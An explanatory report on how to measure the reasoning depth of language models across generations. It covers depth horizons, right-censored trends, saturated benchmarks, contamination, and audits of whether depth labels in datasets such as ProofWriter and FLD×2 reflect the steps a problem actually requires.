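# Measuring how deeply language models reason across generations: depth ceilings, saturated tests and contamination

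## What a reasoning-depth trend is and what is needed to fit one

A reasoning-depth trend is an estimate of how many steps of inference language models can reliably chain together, and how that number has grown from one generation to the next. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers release new ones every few months, and people want to know how much better each reasons than its predecessor. Ordinary test scores measure this poorly. A count of steps looks more promising, but it is hard to get comparable counts for every model.

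### Counting the steps

Deduction means working out what necessarily follows from given premises. It differs from induction, which generalises from examples, and from abduction, which looks for a likely cause. *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* (Belcak, Lanzendörfer and Wattenhofer, 2023) includes an example from RuleTaker, a collection of machine-generated logic puzzles. The relevant parts are: Harry is quiet. Quiet things are green. Anything green and not round is white. Anything white is young. Is Harry young?

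Harry is young, and it takes three steps to show it. Harry is quiet, so he is green. He is green and not round, so he is white. He is white, so he is young. The second step relies on the closed-world convention, under which anything that the text neither states nor implies counts as false, so Harry counts as not round. Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps that a solver must chain to get from the given facts to the answer, so this question has depth 3. "Is Harry green?" has depth 1, and "Is Harry quiet?" has depth 0 because the text states the answer. The rules are deliberately arbitrary so that nobody can tell from general knowledge whether Harry is young.

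The depth of a proof is the number of steps in its longest branch, which can be smaller than the total number of steps. Suppose a rule has two conditions, one that takes two steps to establish and another that takes one. The solver applies four rules in all, but the depth is 3, since the longer branch has two steps and the final rule adds one. A conclusion can also have several proofs of different depths. *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020), which introduced RuleTaker, labels each provable statement with the depth of its shallowest proof. That seems the right choice, because a solver can use the shallowest proof. Many datasets instead report the length of the proof that their generator planted, which may exceed the depth the problem requires.

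### From a curve to a single number

An accuracy-by-depth curve plots the share of problems a model gets right at each depth. It usually starts close to 100% and falls as the reasoning chains get longer. The figures below are invented, for two models on a test where guessing doesn't raise the score.

| Depth | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, % correct | 98 | 90 | 62 | 38 | 20 | 9 |
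| Newer model, % correct | 100 | 99 | 94 | 85 | 74 | 63 |

The depth horizon is the depth at which a model's success rate falls to a chosen level, which is 50% unless stated otherwise. The older model's curve crosses 50% about midway between depths 8 and 12, so its depth horizon is about 10. The newer model stays above 50% throughout this test, so we know only that its horizon is above 20. Statisticians call such a value right-censored.

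Several papers use nearly identical versions of this idea. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines a "horizon length" as the first step at which accuracy drops below a threshold, 50% by default. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly uses the depth at which accuracy crosses a target level, but it counts a run as successful if the final state is correct, whereas Sinha and colleagues require the model to complete the whole task without a mistake. Deduction tests mostly mark only the final answer, which a model can get right through faulty reasoning, so a horizon from such a test may somewhat overstate how deeply the model reasons.

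The 50% threshold is a practical choice. The curve is usually steep there, so a modest number of problems will locate the crossing, whereas telling 99% from 98% takes far more. Someone who wants to rely on a model's reasoning chains would care more about the shallower depth at which it still succeeds 95% or 99% of the time.

True/false tests need a different threshold, though. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a statement is provable from a set of rules. Exactly half of the statements are, so random guessing would score 50% on average. A failing model's curve levels off around 50% instead of passing through it, which makes the point where it crosses 50% mostly noise. The natural substitute is a threshold of 75%, halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

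It also matters what else changes as depth increases. In the same Prolog test (Prolog is a programming language built on logical rules), the median problem grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22, because longer proofs need more rules. A fall in accuracy could therefore come from the depth of the reasoning or from the length of the text. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the content of each task fixed and varies the number of steps, which at least rules out a change of subject matter as the explanation.

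A trend takes one horizon per model and plots it against the model's release date. The best-known template comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measure the length of a task by the time that skilled people need for it, not by inference steps, but the procedure carries over. They fit a curve of success against task length for each model and read off the 50% point. Then they fit a straight line to the logarithm of those points against release date, by which they mean the day on which the developer first publicly announced the model. With depth in place of time, the line is

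$$\log_2 H = a + b\,t$$

where *H* is the depth horizon, *t* is the release date in years, and *a* and *b* are the numbers to estimate. The horizon doubles every 1/*b* years. If *b* came out at 2, for instance, it would double every six months.

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so a rise from 5 steps to 10 takes up as much room as a rise from 50 to 100, and doubling at regular intervals appears as a straight line. This scale is reasonable here because in the simplest model, where the chance of success at depth *d* is *p* to the power *d*, halving a small per-step error rate roughly doubles the horizon. Real horizons may not fall on a straight line, so the fit has to be checked against data.

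### Why steps and not scores

In the invented table, the older model averages 53% across all depths and the newer one 86%. If the test had stopped at depth 4, the same models would average 94% and 99.5%. Neither pair of averages measures how much better the newer model is, because both depend on the mix of problems the test's designers chose. The older model's horizon does not depend on the mix in this way. An analyst needs enough deep problems to measure it, but adding another thousand easy ones would not change it much.

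Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we can only say whether AI is speeding up, slowing down or improving exponentially if we have a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Benchmark percentages can usually rank two models, but they are not such a scale, because a ten-point gain near the top of a test may reflect far more or far less progress than one in the middle.

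Depth has the advantage that steps can be counted, and twenty are twice as many as ten. But a model that can chain twice as many steps is not necessarily twice as good at reasoning. Lewis is just as unwilling to read METR's time horizons as a direct measure of capability, even though minutes have a true zero and can be doubled, and the same objection applies to depth. Depth also leaves out search. Al-Negheimish and colleagues allow only one rule for each predicate, so a solver never has to choose between routes or back out of a dead end. A twenty-step chain with ten plausible rules at every step would be much harder, but its depth would still be 20. A depth trend is therefore evidence about chaining steps of a particular kind, and any claim about reasoning in general needs a further argument.

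### What the fit needs

A credible fit needs problems deeper than the best model can solve, accurate depth labels, test items that the models have not trained on, and one scale for all model generations.

A test's depth ceiling is the depth of its deepest problems. If a model can solve even those, the test doesn't have the deep enough problems that fitting a trend requires. In the table, the ceiling was 20, and the newer model's horizon is known only to be above that. Since newer models are generally stronger, these right-censored horizons are concentrated at the recent end of the plot, which is the end most people care about. An analyst who enters "above 20" as "20" will bend the trend line downwards and may report a slowdown that never happened.

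A low depth ceiling is present from the day a test is written, and it leads to saturation once models are good enough. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest that the test appears to allow. If the top models bunch together well below that level, the paper calls it stagnation, and a better model may still score clearly higher. A test made up largely of shallow problems can look saturated on its average score while its few deep problems still separate the leading models.

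The second obstacle is weak depth labels. If a problem labeled depth 12 has a three-step shortcut, solving it is evidence of only three steps of reasoning, so counting it as depth 12 makes the estimated horizon too long.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close equivalents of them, in a model's training data. It lets a model score well on chains it could not have worked out unaided. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exact duplicates, which repeat a test item verbatim apart from formatting, from semantic duplicates, which have different wording but the same logical core, such as Harry's puzzle retold with loud blue robots. Learning to solve a semantic duplicate is enough to solve the test item. Contamination harms a trend most because it tends to grow with release date. A test published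 in 2020 cannot have been in the training data of a 2019 model, but it can be in the data of any model trained after that. Contamination can therefore steepen the trend line as well as raise individual points.

The usual solution to both a low depth ceiling and leaked items is a procedural generator, a program that produces new problems with known answers on demand, at a difficulty set by parameters. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) offers a library of more than 100 generators, each with a program that checks the answers. Some of their parameters control difficulty directly (the number of nodes in a graph, for example), some control structure, including proof depth, and some change only the presentation, such as variable names. Unlike a fixed dataset, which has one set of items and one maximum depth, a generator lets an evaluator draw fresh items for every model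 and increase the depth as models improve.

A generator cannot guarantee that its *kind* of problem is new to the model. Stojanovski and colleagues built their library for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training that rewards a model whenever a program confirms its answer, so the same code can supply both training and test problems. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the concern with school maths. A model that has seen three questions may need to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may answer the next by something more like muscle memory. The paper distinguishes this task contamination, where a benchmark's training examples are in the model's data, from leaks of the test items themselves.

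A trend needs every model measured on one scale, but evaluators retire old tests and rarely run old models on the new ones. Kwa and colleagues give this as a reason for their own method, since individual benchmarks saturate too quickly for anyone to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 on any one of them. Measuring depth in steps doesn't solve the problem, because a step can involve very different work in different tasks. In one of Chapra and colleagues' tasks, each step adds an alliance or a rivalry among ten agents, and the model must then update every relationship that the new one implies. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model only looks up a number at each step and adds it to a running total.

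### Generations, thinking budgets and tools

A model generation is one release in a developer's succession of models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the term this way for Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and for OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The horizontal axis of a trend should show release dates rather than generation numbers, because releases are unevenly spaced. Opus 4.5 came out six months after Opus 4, and Opus 4.6 came out only three months after that.

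Each point on the plot also depends on how the evaluator ran the model. Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the thinking budget limits how many tokens they can use for this. Deeper problems generally need more tokens, so a tight budget can cause a drop in accuracy that looks like a limit on depth. Al-Negheimish and colleagues capped output at 64,000 tokens for most of their models and acknowledge that a larger allowance might raise accuracy, especially on the longest chains.

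Developers' own effort settings are not much help in matching budgets, because "high" at one company may not mean the same number of tokens as "high" at another. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) lists several models separately at medium, high and extra-high effort, partly because a different budget can change accuracy substantially. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range and reporting accuracy as a function of the computation used. A comparison at a single small budget would be formally fair, but it could hide progress if newer models make better use of extra tokens.

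Tools matter even more. A Prolog interpreter, the standard program for running such sets of rules, solves the largest problems in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' test in about half a second. A model allowed to run code could pass the entire chain to the interpreter, and its accuracy would then depend on whether it had copied the rules correctly and hardly at all on depth. A horizon measured with an interpreter therefore does not belong on the same trend line as one measured without.

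## Checking the deepest problem in the test: RuleTaker, ProofWriter and their successors

An analyst choosing an existing test should check the depth of its deepest problem and how many problems it has at that depth. RuleTaker and its successor ProofWriter are sensible places to start, because researchers still use them and many later deduction tests resemble them. The questions in both go no deeper than depth 5.

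### How the puzzles are made

RuleTaker's generator first writes a small random "theory" of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules. Half of the theories only give attributes to people (Alan is big), and the other half also relate animals to one another (the cat chases the dog). Each kind comes with and without negation. The generator works out everything that follows from the theory and picks one true conclusion at each depth from 0 to the dataset's maximum. For each, it makes a false statement by negating a conclusion of the same depth. It then adds an equal number of questions based on facts that the theory doesn't prove. Templates turn the theories and questions into stilted English, such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind."

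Clark and colleagues made five datasets this way, with 100,000 questions in each and maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. An unprovable statement has no proof to measure, so they gave it the depth at which the attempt to prove it fails.

ProofWriter is both a model and the revised datasets released with it. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) regenerated the theories to fix some mistakes in the handling of negation, and released a closed-world version and an open-world version, which has a third answer, Unknown. In the open-world version, the answer to "Is Harry young?" from the previous section's puzzle becomes Unknown, because we don't know whether Harry is round and so can't apply the rule about things that are not round.

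In the open-world version, accuracy plotted by depth can mislead because the share of questions whose answer is Unknown changes with depth. Most attempts to prove an unprovable statement fail early, so most of these statements have shallow depths. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, found that Unknown is the right answer to 69% of the questions at depth 0 and 3% at depth 5. The accuracy of a model that always answered Unknown would therefore fall steeply with depth, even though the model did no reasoning. Huang and colleagues avoid this by drawing equal numbers of True, False and Unknown questions at each depth, which fixes the score for guessing at one third. The closed-world version is already close to evenly split.

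Two smaller sets use less mechanical English. Birds-Electricity has 5,270 questions about hand-written rules that determine which birds can fly and when a circuit works. Its conclusions are at most four steps deep. For ParaRules, crowdworkers reworded the facts and rules so that "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold".

### Why the questions stop at depth 5

Clark and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, could learn to chain rules in general or would only handle chains no longer than those in their training data. To test this, it was enough to train models on proofs up to depth 3 and test them on proofs up to depth 5.

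They don't seem to justify the number five, but going much deeper would have been awkward. The generator can't target a given depth, so it produces random theories and discards those without a deep enough conclusion. The models of the time could also read only about 512 tokens, which limited the size of a theory.

The theories contain deeper conclusions than the questions test. Tafjord and colleagues report that the depth-5 theories contain conclusions up to ten steps deep, which is possible even with nine rules because a rule can apply to several individuals. Even the dataset in which every question is a simple lookup has closed-world theories with conclusions at depth 8. An analyst could turn some of these deeper conclusions into new questions without writing a generator, though there may not be many, because the theories are random.

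### What the first models could do

In the first experiments, Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to output only true or false. The table gives its accuracy on the test questions in the depth-5 dataset. Each of the last five columns is for a separate copy of the model, trained on questions up to the depth shown.

| Depth of question | Questions | Trained to 0 | Trained to 1 | Trained to 2 | Trained to 3 | Trained to 5 |
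|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,299 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4,434 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 2,915 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 2,396 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 2,134 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 2,003 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |
| All | 20,192 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |

The copy trained on questions up to depth 3 got 97.6% at depth 5, the generalisation Clark and colleagues were looking for. The copy trained only on lookups did much worse than guessing on deep questions, because it had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it, and most deep questions are about facts that follow from the theory.

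In 2020 a model could already answer nearly all depth-5 questions correctly, but only after training on some 70,000 questions from the same generator. These scores should not go on the same trend line as those of a chatbot that is given the puzzles without such training.

Training on deeper proofs did not always help. On the largest set of circuit questions, the model trained on proofs up to depth 1 scored 97.5%, while the one trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%. Clark and colleagues traced most of the failures to a kind of question that was very rare in the training data, so the drop is weak evidence about depth.

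Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *PROVER*, trained RoBERTa to produce a proof along with each answer. At least 98.8% of its answers were correct at every depth, but the share of exactly correct proofs fell from 98.4% at depth 0 to 65.1% at depth 5. A single wrong link made a proof count as incorrect, and on average the model found six of the seven links in a depth-5 proof. On ParaRules, a separate test set from the main one, accuracy fell between depth 0 and depth 4 from 99.7% to 88.0% for answers and from 99.5% to 76.1% for proofs. The number of ParaRules questions also dropped, from 2,968 at depth 0 to 142 at depth 4.

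Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of producing proofs, both using Google's T5 model. The all-at-once version writes the answer and the entire proof together. The iterative version generates a conclusion that takes one inference step, adds it to the theory, and repeats until it finds nothing new. It then checks whether the statement or its negation is among the conclusions. After training on theories from the sets up to depth 3, the iterative version got 87.8% of closed-world proofs right at depth 5, compared with 27.4% for the all-at-once version. It only has to make one inference at a time, so a longer chain mostly means repeating the same step more often. However, it derives everything it can, relevant or not, and the growing text can exceed the model's input limit.

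Scoring only the answers would have hidden much of this gap. In the open-world test, the all-at-once model answered 93.7% of the depth-5 questions correctly but gave a correct proof for only 35.1%. A smaller T5, with about a fourteenth as many parameters, beat the larger one on closed-world answers at depth 5 (92.3% to 72.9%) but produced fewer correct proofs (12.4% to 27.4%). The proofs are better evidence for a claim about reasoning depth.

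### Depth 5 in 2025 and 2026

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) rate the saturation of both RuleTaker and ProofWriter as high. But published scores for leading models at ProofWriter's depth 5 are hard to find, so the evidence that they have mastered it is partly indirect.

Accuracy at the greatest depth is hard to check partly because evaluators use small samples or pool the depths. *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses a random sample of 500 ProofWriter questions from depths 1 to 5, and a single accuracy for such a sample does not measure accuracy at depth 5. *Prove What You Can* (2026) has 45 questions at each depth, so its results can be broken down by depth. But a model that got all 45 right at depth 5 could still have a true error rate of about one in fifteen.

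The best evidence comes from ProLong, the Prolog test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues. All eight 2026 models they tested scored close to 100% on shallow problems. Four models with downloadable weights, one with only 4 billion parameters, averaged 97.8% at depth 4, where the typical problem is short enough to fit in a 2020 model's context window. Their average fell to 89.5% at depth 6 and 69.8% at depth 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12.

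If ProLong had stopped at depth 5, these models would have looked much alike, and the depth horizons of all the strong ones would have been right-censored. ProofWriter's task is somewhat different, because it uses English and most of the facts in its theories are irrelevant to the question. Still, it would be surprising if a model that can follow a dozen Prolog rules had much trouble following five rules in English.

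ProofWriter remains useful for testing models that have to answer without writing out any steps. Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, this way on the balanced open-world questions. It scored 40.3%, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Further training on synthetic proofs that gradually got harder raised this to 54.9%. A depth-5 test can therefore still measure how well models reason without written steps, but this is a different ability from reasoning with a large thinking budget and needs its own trend line.

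### How deep the later tests go

Many later tests changed the language or the logic but added little depth. Experts wrote the problems in FOLIO. *JustLogic* (2025) takes its sentences from a database of natural text, and ProverQA uses a language model for the wording and a theorem prover to check the answers. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) makes RuleTaker theories harder by building them from random 3SAT problems, in which the solver must decide whether a long list of conditions can all be true together.

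The table lists the depth ceilings of these and other tests. A dash means that the source gives no count for the deepest level.

| Test | Maximum depth | Questions at that depth | Questions in all | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRules (test set) | 4 | 142 | 8,008 | Saha and colleagues |
| Web of Lies | 4 | 250 | 250 | Huang and colleagues |
| RuleTaker (depth-5 test set) | 5 | 2,003 | 20,192 | Clark and colleagues |
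| PrOntoQA | 5 | — | no fixed size | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |
| LogicNLI | 5 | — | 30,000 | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |
| Multi-LogiEval | 5 | — | 1,552 | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |
| FOLIO | 7 | — | 1,435 | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |
| JustLogic | 7 | — | 4,897 | Huang and colleagues |
| FLD | 8 | — | 30,000 | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |
| ProverQA | 9 | — | 1,497 | *Prove What You Can*; Huang and colleagues |
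| ProLong | 22 | 200 | 2,400 | Al-Negheimish and colleagues |
| ProofGrid | over 100 | — | 3,000 | Arkoudas and Batzoglou |

These depths are only roughly comparable. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe theirs as a rough ceiling on difficulty, but one figure in the same column, 2.7 for EntailmentBank, must be an average. What counts as a step also differs from test to test. In Web of Lies, the depth is the number of speakers, each of whom comments on another's honesty, whereas Arkoudas and Batzoglou's own test, ProofGrid, requires complete formal proofs. A problem may also not need as many steps as its stated depth. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) found that ProofWriter problems labelled depth 5 usually do need that many, while most problems in FLD×2, a later version of FLD, do not need as many as their label states.

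CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, often appears in such lists. It is missing here because it tests induction. The solver must work out from examples that a parent's parent is a grandparent, whereas RuleTaker states every rule.

A test's low depth ceiling may come only from how its generator was coded, so it is worth checking the generator before giving up on a test that seems too shallow. PrOntoQA's puzzles place invented creatures in a hierarchy of categories, and its original generator takes a random path through only 17 category names. Huang and colleagues found that this generator cannot produce problems deeper than about five steps. They replaced the random hierarchy with a single chain, added several hundred names, and produced problems up to depth 64.

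### Thin bins and flattering averages

RuleTaker's generator picks the same number of provable conclusions at every depth, but most unprovable statements are at shallow depths, so 31% of the questions in the depth-5 test set are at depth 0 and only 10% are at depth 5. A model that was perfect up to depth 4 and guessed at random on depth 5 would therefore still average 95%. On ParaRules, a model that guessed at depth 4 and answered everything else correctly would average 99.1%.

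Something similar happened with real models. The RoBERTa copy trained to depth 2 averaged 83.9% but got only 37.2% at depth 5. Saha and colleagues report that their model beat RuleTaker by 15 points when both had trained only on lookups, but that figure covers the whole depth-5 test set, so readers can't tell whether the gain came at depth 1 or depth 5.

Breaking the score down by depth solves this problem, but the deepest bin may be too small to compare models. On the 142 ParaRules questions at depth 4, RuleTaker scored 90.1%, PRover 88.0% and ProofWriter 91.5%, or about 128, 125 and 130 correct answers. The best and worst scores are five questions apart, which is less than the margin of error on each score, around seven questions (five percentage points).

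The 2,003 depth-5 questions in RuleTaker's main test set come from roughly a thousand theories, so they are not fully independent. Juran and colleagues found that ProofWriter's depth-5 questions use only 42 distinct combinations of required rule types. A model that handles those 42 well could score close to 100% and still fail on a five-step problem that requires a different combination.

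## Checking whether the depth label states what a problem requires

The stated depth of a logic problem is often the length of the proof used to generate it. To make a problem of depth 5, the generator builds a five-step proof, gives the solver the facts and rules that the proof starts from, and adds some irrelevant ones. Five steps are therefore enough to reach the answer, but the solver may need fewer, because the same premises can allow a shorter proof that the generator didn't check for.

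The labels in RuleTaker and ProofWriter already give the depth of each question's shallowest proof, and the problems aren't built around a proof chosen in advance. For ProofWriter, Tafjord and colleagues recorded every possible proof of each provable question, and some depth-5 questions have more than 3,000 proofs.

For one family of ProofGrid problems, Arkoudas and Batzoglou take each problem's depth from the proof that Vampire, an automated theorem prover, found. That works for tasks in which a model checks that same proof. They give no depth for tasks in which a model writes its own proof, because the model might find a simpler one.

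### A five-step chain with 42 proofs

Juran and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of implications. The premises are a, a→b, b→c, c→d, d→e and e→f, where a→b means "if a, then b". The goal is to prove f.

The obvious proof applies one implication at a time, deriving b from a, c from b, and so on up to f. Each step uses the rule modus ponens. If that is the only rule allowed, there is only one proof, and a solver can't skip any of its five steps.

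A second rule, hypothetical syllogism, lets a solver infer a→c from a→b and b→c. The solver can then merge neighbouring implications before applying them, in any order. There are 42 ways to combine six premises in a row, two neighbours at a time, and each gives a different proof. Every proof uses all six premises and takes five steps, but no step appears in all 42. Even the last step varies, since one proof ends by applying e→f to e and another by applying a→f to a.

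Some of the new proofs are also shallower. For example, a solver can derive b from a, merge b→c and c→d into b→d, and merge d→e and e→f into d→f. None of these three steps depends on another. Applying b→d to b then gives d, and applying d→f to d gives f. The proof still has five steps, but its longest branch has only three.

| Rules allowed | Proofs | Shallowest proof | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Forced share |
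|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Modus ponens and hypothetical syllogism | 42 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

A step is one application of a rule to particular premises, giving a particular conclusion. A step is mandatory if every proof contains it, which can be tested by forbidding the step and checking whether the goal can still be derived. The number of mandatory steps is the problem's required depth. The shallowest proof is the one whose longest branch is shortest, and the smallest proof is the one with the fewest steps. The forced share is the number of mandatory steps divided by the number of steps in the smallest proof.

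### Why depth depends on the rules

All of these numbers depend on the inference rules used to count the steps. Adding the valid rule "from these six premises, infer f" would turn the chain into a one-step problem. So a depth figure means little unless it is reported with those rules.

Adding rules can make a mandatory step optional but can't make an optional step mandatory, because any proof that avoided the step still works. So a step that an analyst finds optional is optional for any solver with at least the listed rules, while a finding that a step is mandatory holds only for those rules. We don't know whether a language model uses only the listed rules, and it may well take two small steps at once.

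Juran and colleagues tested how much the depth labels depend on the choice of rules by adding rules that fuse two steps into one. The average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7, but problems mostly kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between the old and new counts. For the depth of the shallowest proof, the correlation was 0.98. The order of problems by depth therefore seems fairly robust, more so than the exact number of steps.

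### What the datasets require

In November 2026, Juran and colleagues published an audit of eight datasets. They translated each problem's logical form into a set of rules and used a program to find the mandatory steps. They also checked that the translation gave the right answers, which it did for all 11,376 of ProofWriter's True/False questions. The table gives averages for the datasets in which they could count steps.

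| Dataset | Problems in sample | Shallowest proof | Smallest proof | Mandatory steps | Forced share | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 300 | 5.00 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 94% | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 400 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 68% | 18% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | 400 | 2.79 | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | at least 22% | 71% |
| Blocksworld | 501 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 84% | 0% |

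ProofWriter does well. Its label matches the depth of the shallowest proof, but the label was defined that way, so the match only confirms that the program works. The more interesting result is that a solver can skip almost none of the steps.

This result still depends on which steps the translation allows. A solver can apply ProofWriter's rules to facts, but it can't combine two rules. If it could, a solver working on Harry's puzzle might first combine "anything green and not round is white" with "anything white is young", which would give it a second route to the answer.

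*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLD×2, a collection of training problems that uses about 50 rules of inference, compared with two in RuleTaker. The researchers included rules such as syllogism and contraposition because models struggle with the long proofs needed to reach the same conclusions with more basic rules. Each of these rules replaces several smaller steps, so it isn't surprising that FLD×2 problems have many alternative proofs.

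The mandatory step counts, 4.74 for ProofWriter and 2.08 for FLD×2, are not directly comparable because the audit allowed merging implications only for FLD×2. The size of the smallest proof is a fairer comparison, since merging rearranges the steps of a chain without reducing their number. ProofWriter's smallest proof is still much longer, at 5.05 steps compared with 3.08 for FLD×2.

The shortfall in FLD×2 grows with depth. FLD×2 counts steps that only apply a general statement to a named individual, but the audit does not, so the second row of the next table leaves those steps out.

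| Stated depth in FLD×2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated depth on the audit's count | 0.86 | 1.97 | 2.56 | 3.29 | 4.35 |
| Smallest proof | 0.86 | 1.93 | 2.56 | 3.17 | 3.08 |
| Shallowest proof | 0.86 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Mandatory steps | 0.84 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 2.08 |
| Number of minimal proofs | 1.02 | 1.46 | 2.18 | 2.62 | 3.56 |

Up to depth 4, the smallest proof is about as long as the label implies. At depth 5, about half the problems have a shortcut, and the shallowest proof is on average no deeper than at depth 4. However, the depth-4 figures come from only 24 problems. The averages exclude 35% of the depth-5 problems because the audit's rules couldn't derive them. Most of these need a temporary assumption or a statement that something exists.

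Depth labels distort a trend more if their percentage error grows with depth than if it is constant. If every label were double the true depth, every model's horizon would double too, and on a logarithmic axis the trend line would move up without changing its slope. If the labels are about right for shallow problems and too high for deep ones, the line comes out too steep, because the error mostly affects newer models, whose horizons are deeper.

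ProverQA shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) labels a problem easy if its reasoning chain has one or two steps, medium if it has three to five and hard if it has six to nine. Qi, Ma and colleagues built each problem backwards from the goal so that every fact and rule in the chain would contribute to the answer. But Juran and colleagues found that a smaller set of premises was enough in 8% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 54% of hard ones.

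This result came from a solver alone, without any chosen rules of inference, so it doesn't depend on the choice of rules. But it doesn't show how many steps a solver could save.

*JustLogic* passes a similar test. None of its 7,000 problems has a conclusion labelled True that follows from only some of the premises. That is reassuring, but the chain from a to f would also pass, since all 42 of its proofs use all six premises. JustLogic's seven forms of argument also include hypothetical syllogism, which may let solvers avoid some of the steps.

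Blocksworld is a planning task in which a robot hand picks up and stacks blocks until they match a target arrangement. An action is mandatory if every successful plan contains it. On average, 6.3 of the 7.6 actions in the shortest plan are mandatory, and 53% of the problems have only one shortest plan. The length of the shortest plan is therefore a good guide to what a Blocksworld problem requires.

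### Answers that don't need the proof

The length of a proof doesn't usefully measure reasoning if there is a simpler way to guess the answer. Each problem in the Boxes dataset (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives the initial contents of seven boxes, followed by a series of operations that add, remove or move objects. The model must then state what a given box contains at the end. The natural measure of depth is the number of operations that affect that box.

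In the basic version, Juran and colleagues found that a solver only needs the last sentence that mentions each object, however long the story is. Later operations also overwrite earlier ones, so when five or more operations touch a box, its final contents don't depend on all of them in 94% of cases. A harder version moves the contents of a box without naming them. Looking up the last mention then gives the right answer 82% of the time after one operation and 54% after five or more, so a solver has to keep track of the contents.

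ProofWriter has a similar weakness. Its generator makes many false statements by negating true ones, so the answer can often be guessed from whether the statement contains "not". Among 400 test questions whose statements the theory proves or disproves, a rule that answers False whenever the statement contains a negation, and True otherwise, gets 378 right. A chatbot with no exposure to the dataset is unlikely to use this rule, but a model trained on ProofWriter could easily learn it and would then score about as well at depth 5 as at depth 1.

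### Why a problem with no mandatory step can be hard

If required depth counts only the steps that appear in every proof, a problem with two completely separate ten-step proofs has a required depth of zero, even though the solver still has to find ten steps. A problem whose answer is already among the premises also has a required depth of zero, so this count should not be the only measure.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) contains both easy and hard cases. Its puzzles are about a row of houses whose occupants have different names, drinks, hobbies and so on. The solver must fill in a grid from clues such as "the tea drinker lives in House 3". Lin and colleagues remove clues from each puzzle until removing any remaining clue would allow a second solution.

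ZebraLogic has no depth label. Lin and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of possible grids and by how often Z3, a standard solver, runs into a contradiction and has to backtrack.

In the audit, 71% of the cells that a solver can fill in by direct deduction have no mandatory step. In a little under half of these, a clue gives the answer outright or the solver needs a single step. Most of the others take two or more steps, which the solver can arrange in several ways using the same clues. Only 6% of cells have a second set of sufficient clues.

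A correct answer in a single cell is therefore weak evidence that a model followed any particular line of reasoning. A fully correct grid is better evidence, because the full solution requires every clue. Lin and colleagues mainly report the share of puzzles in which every cell is right.

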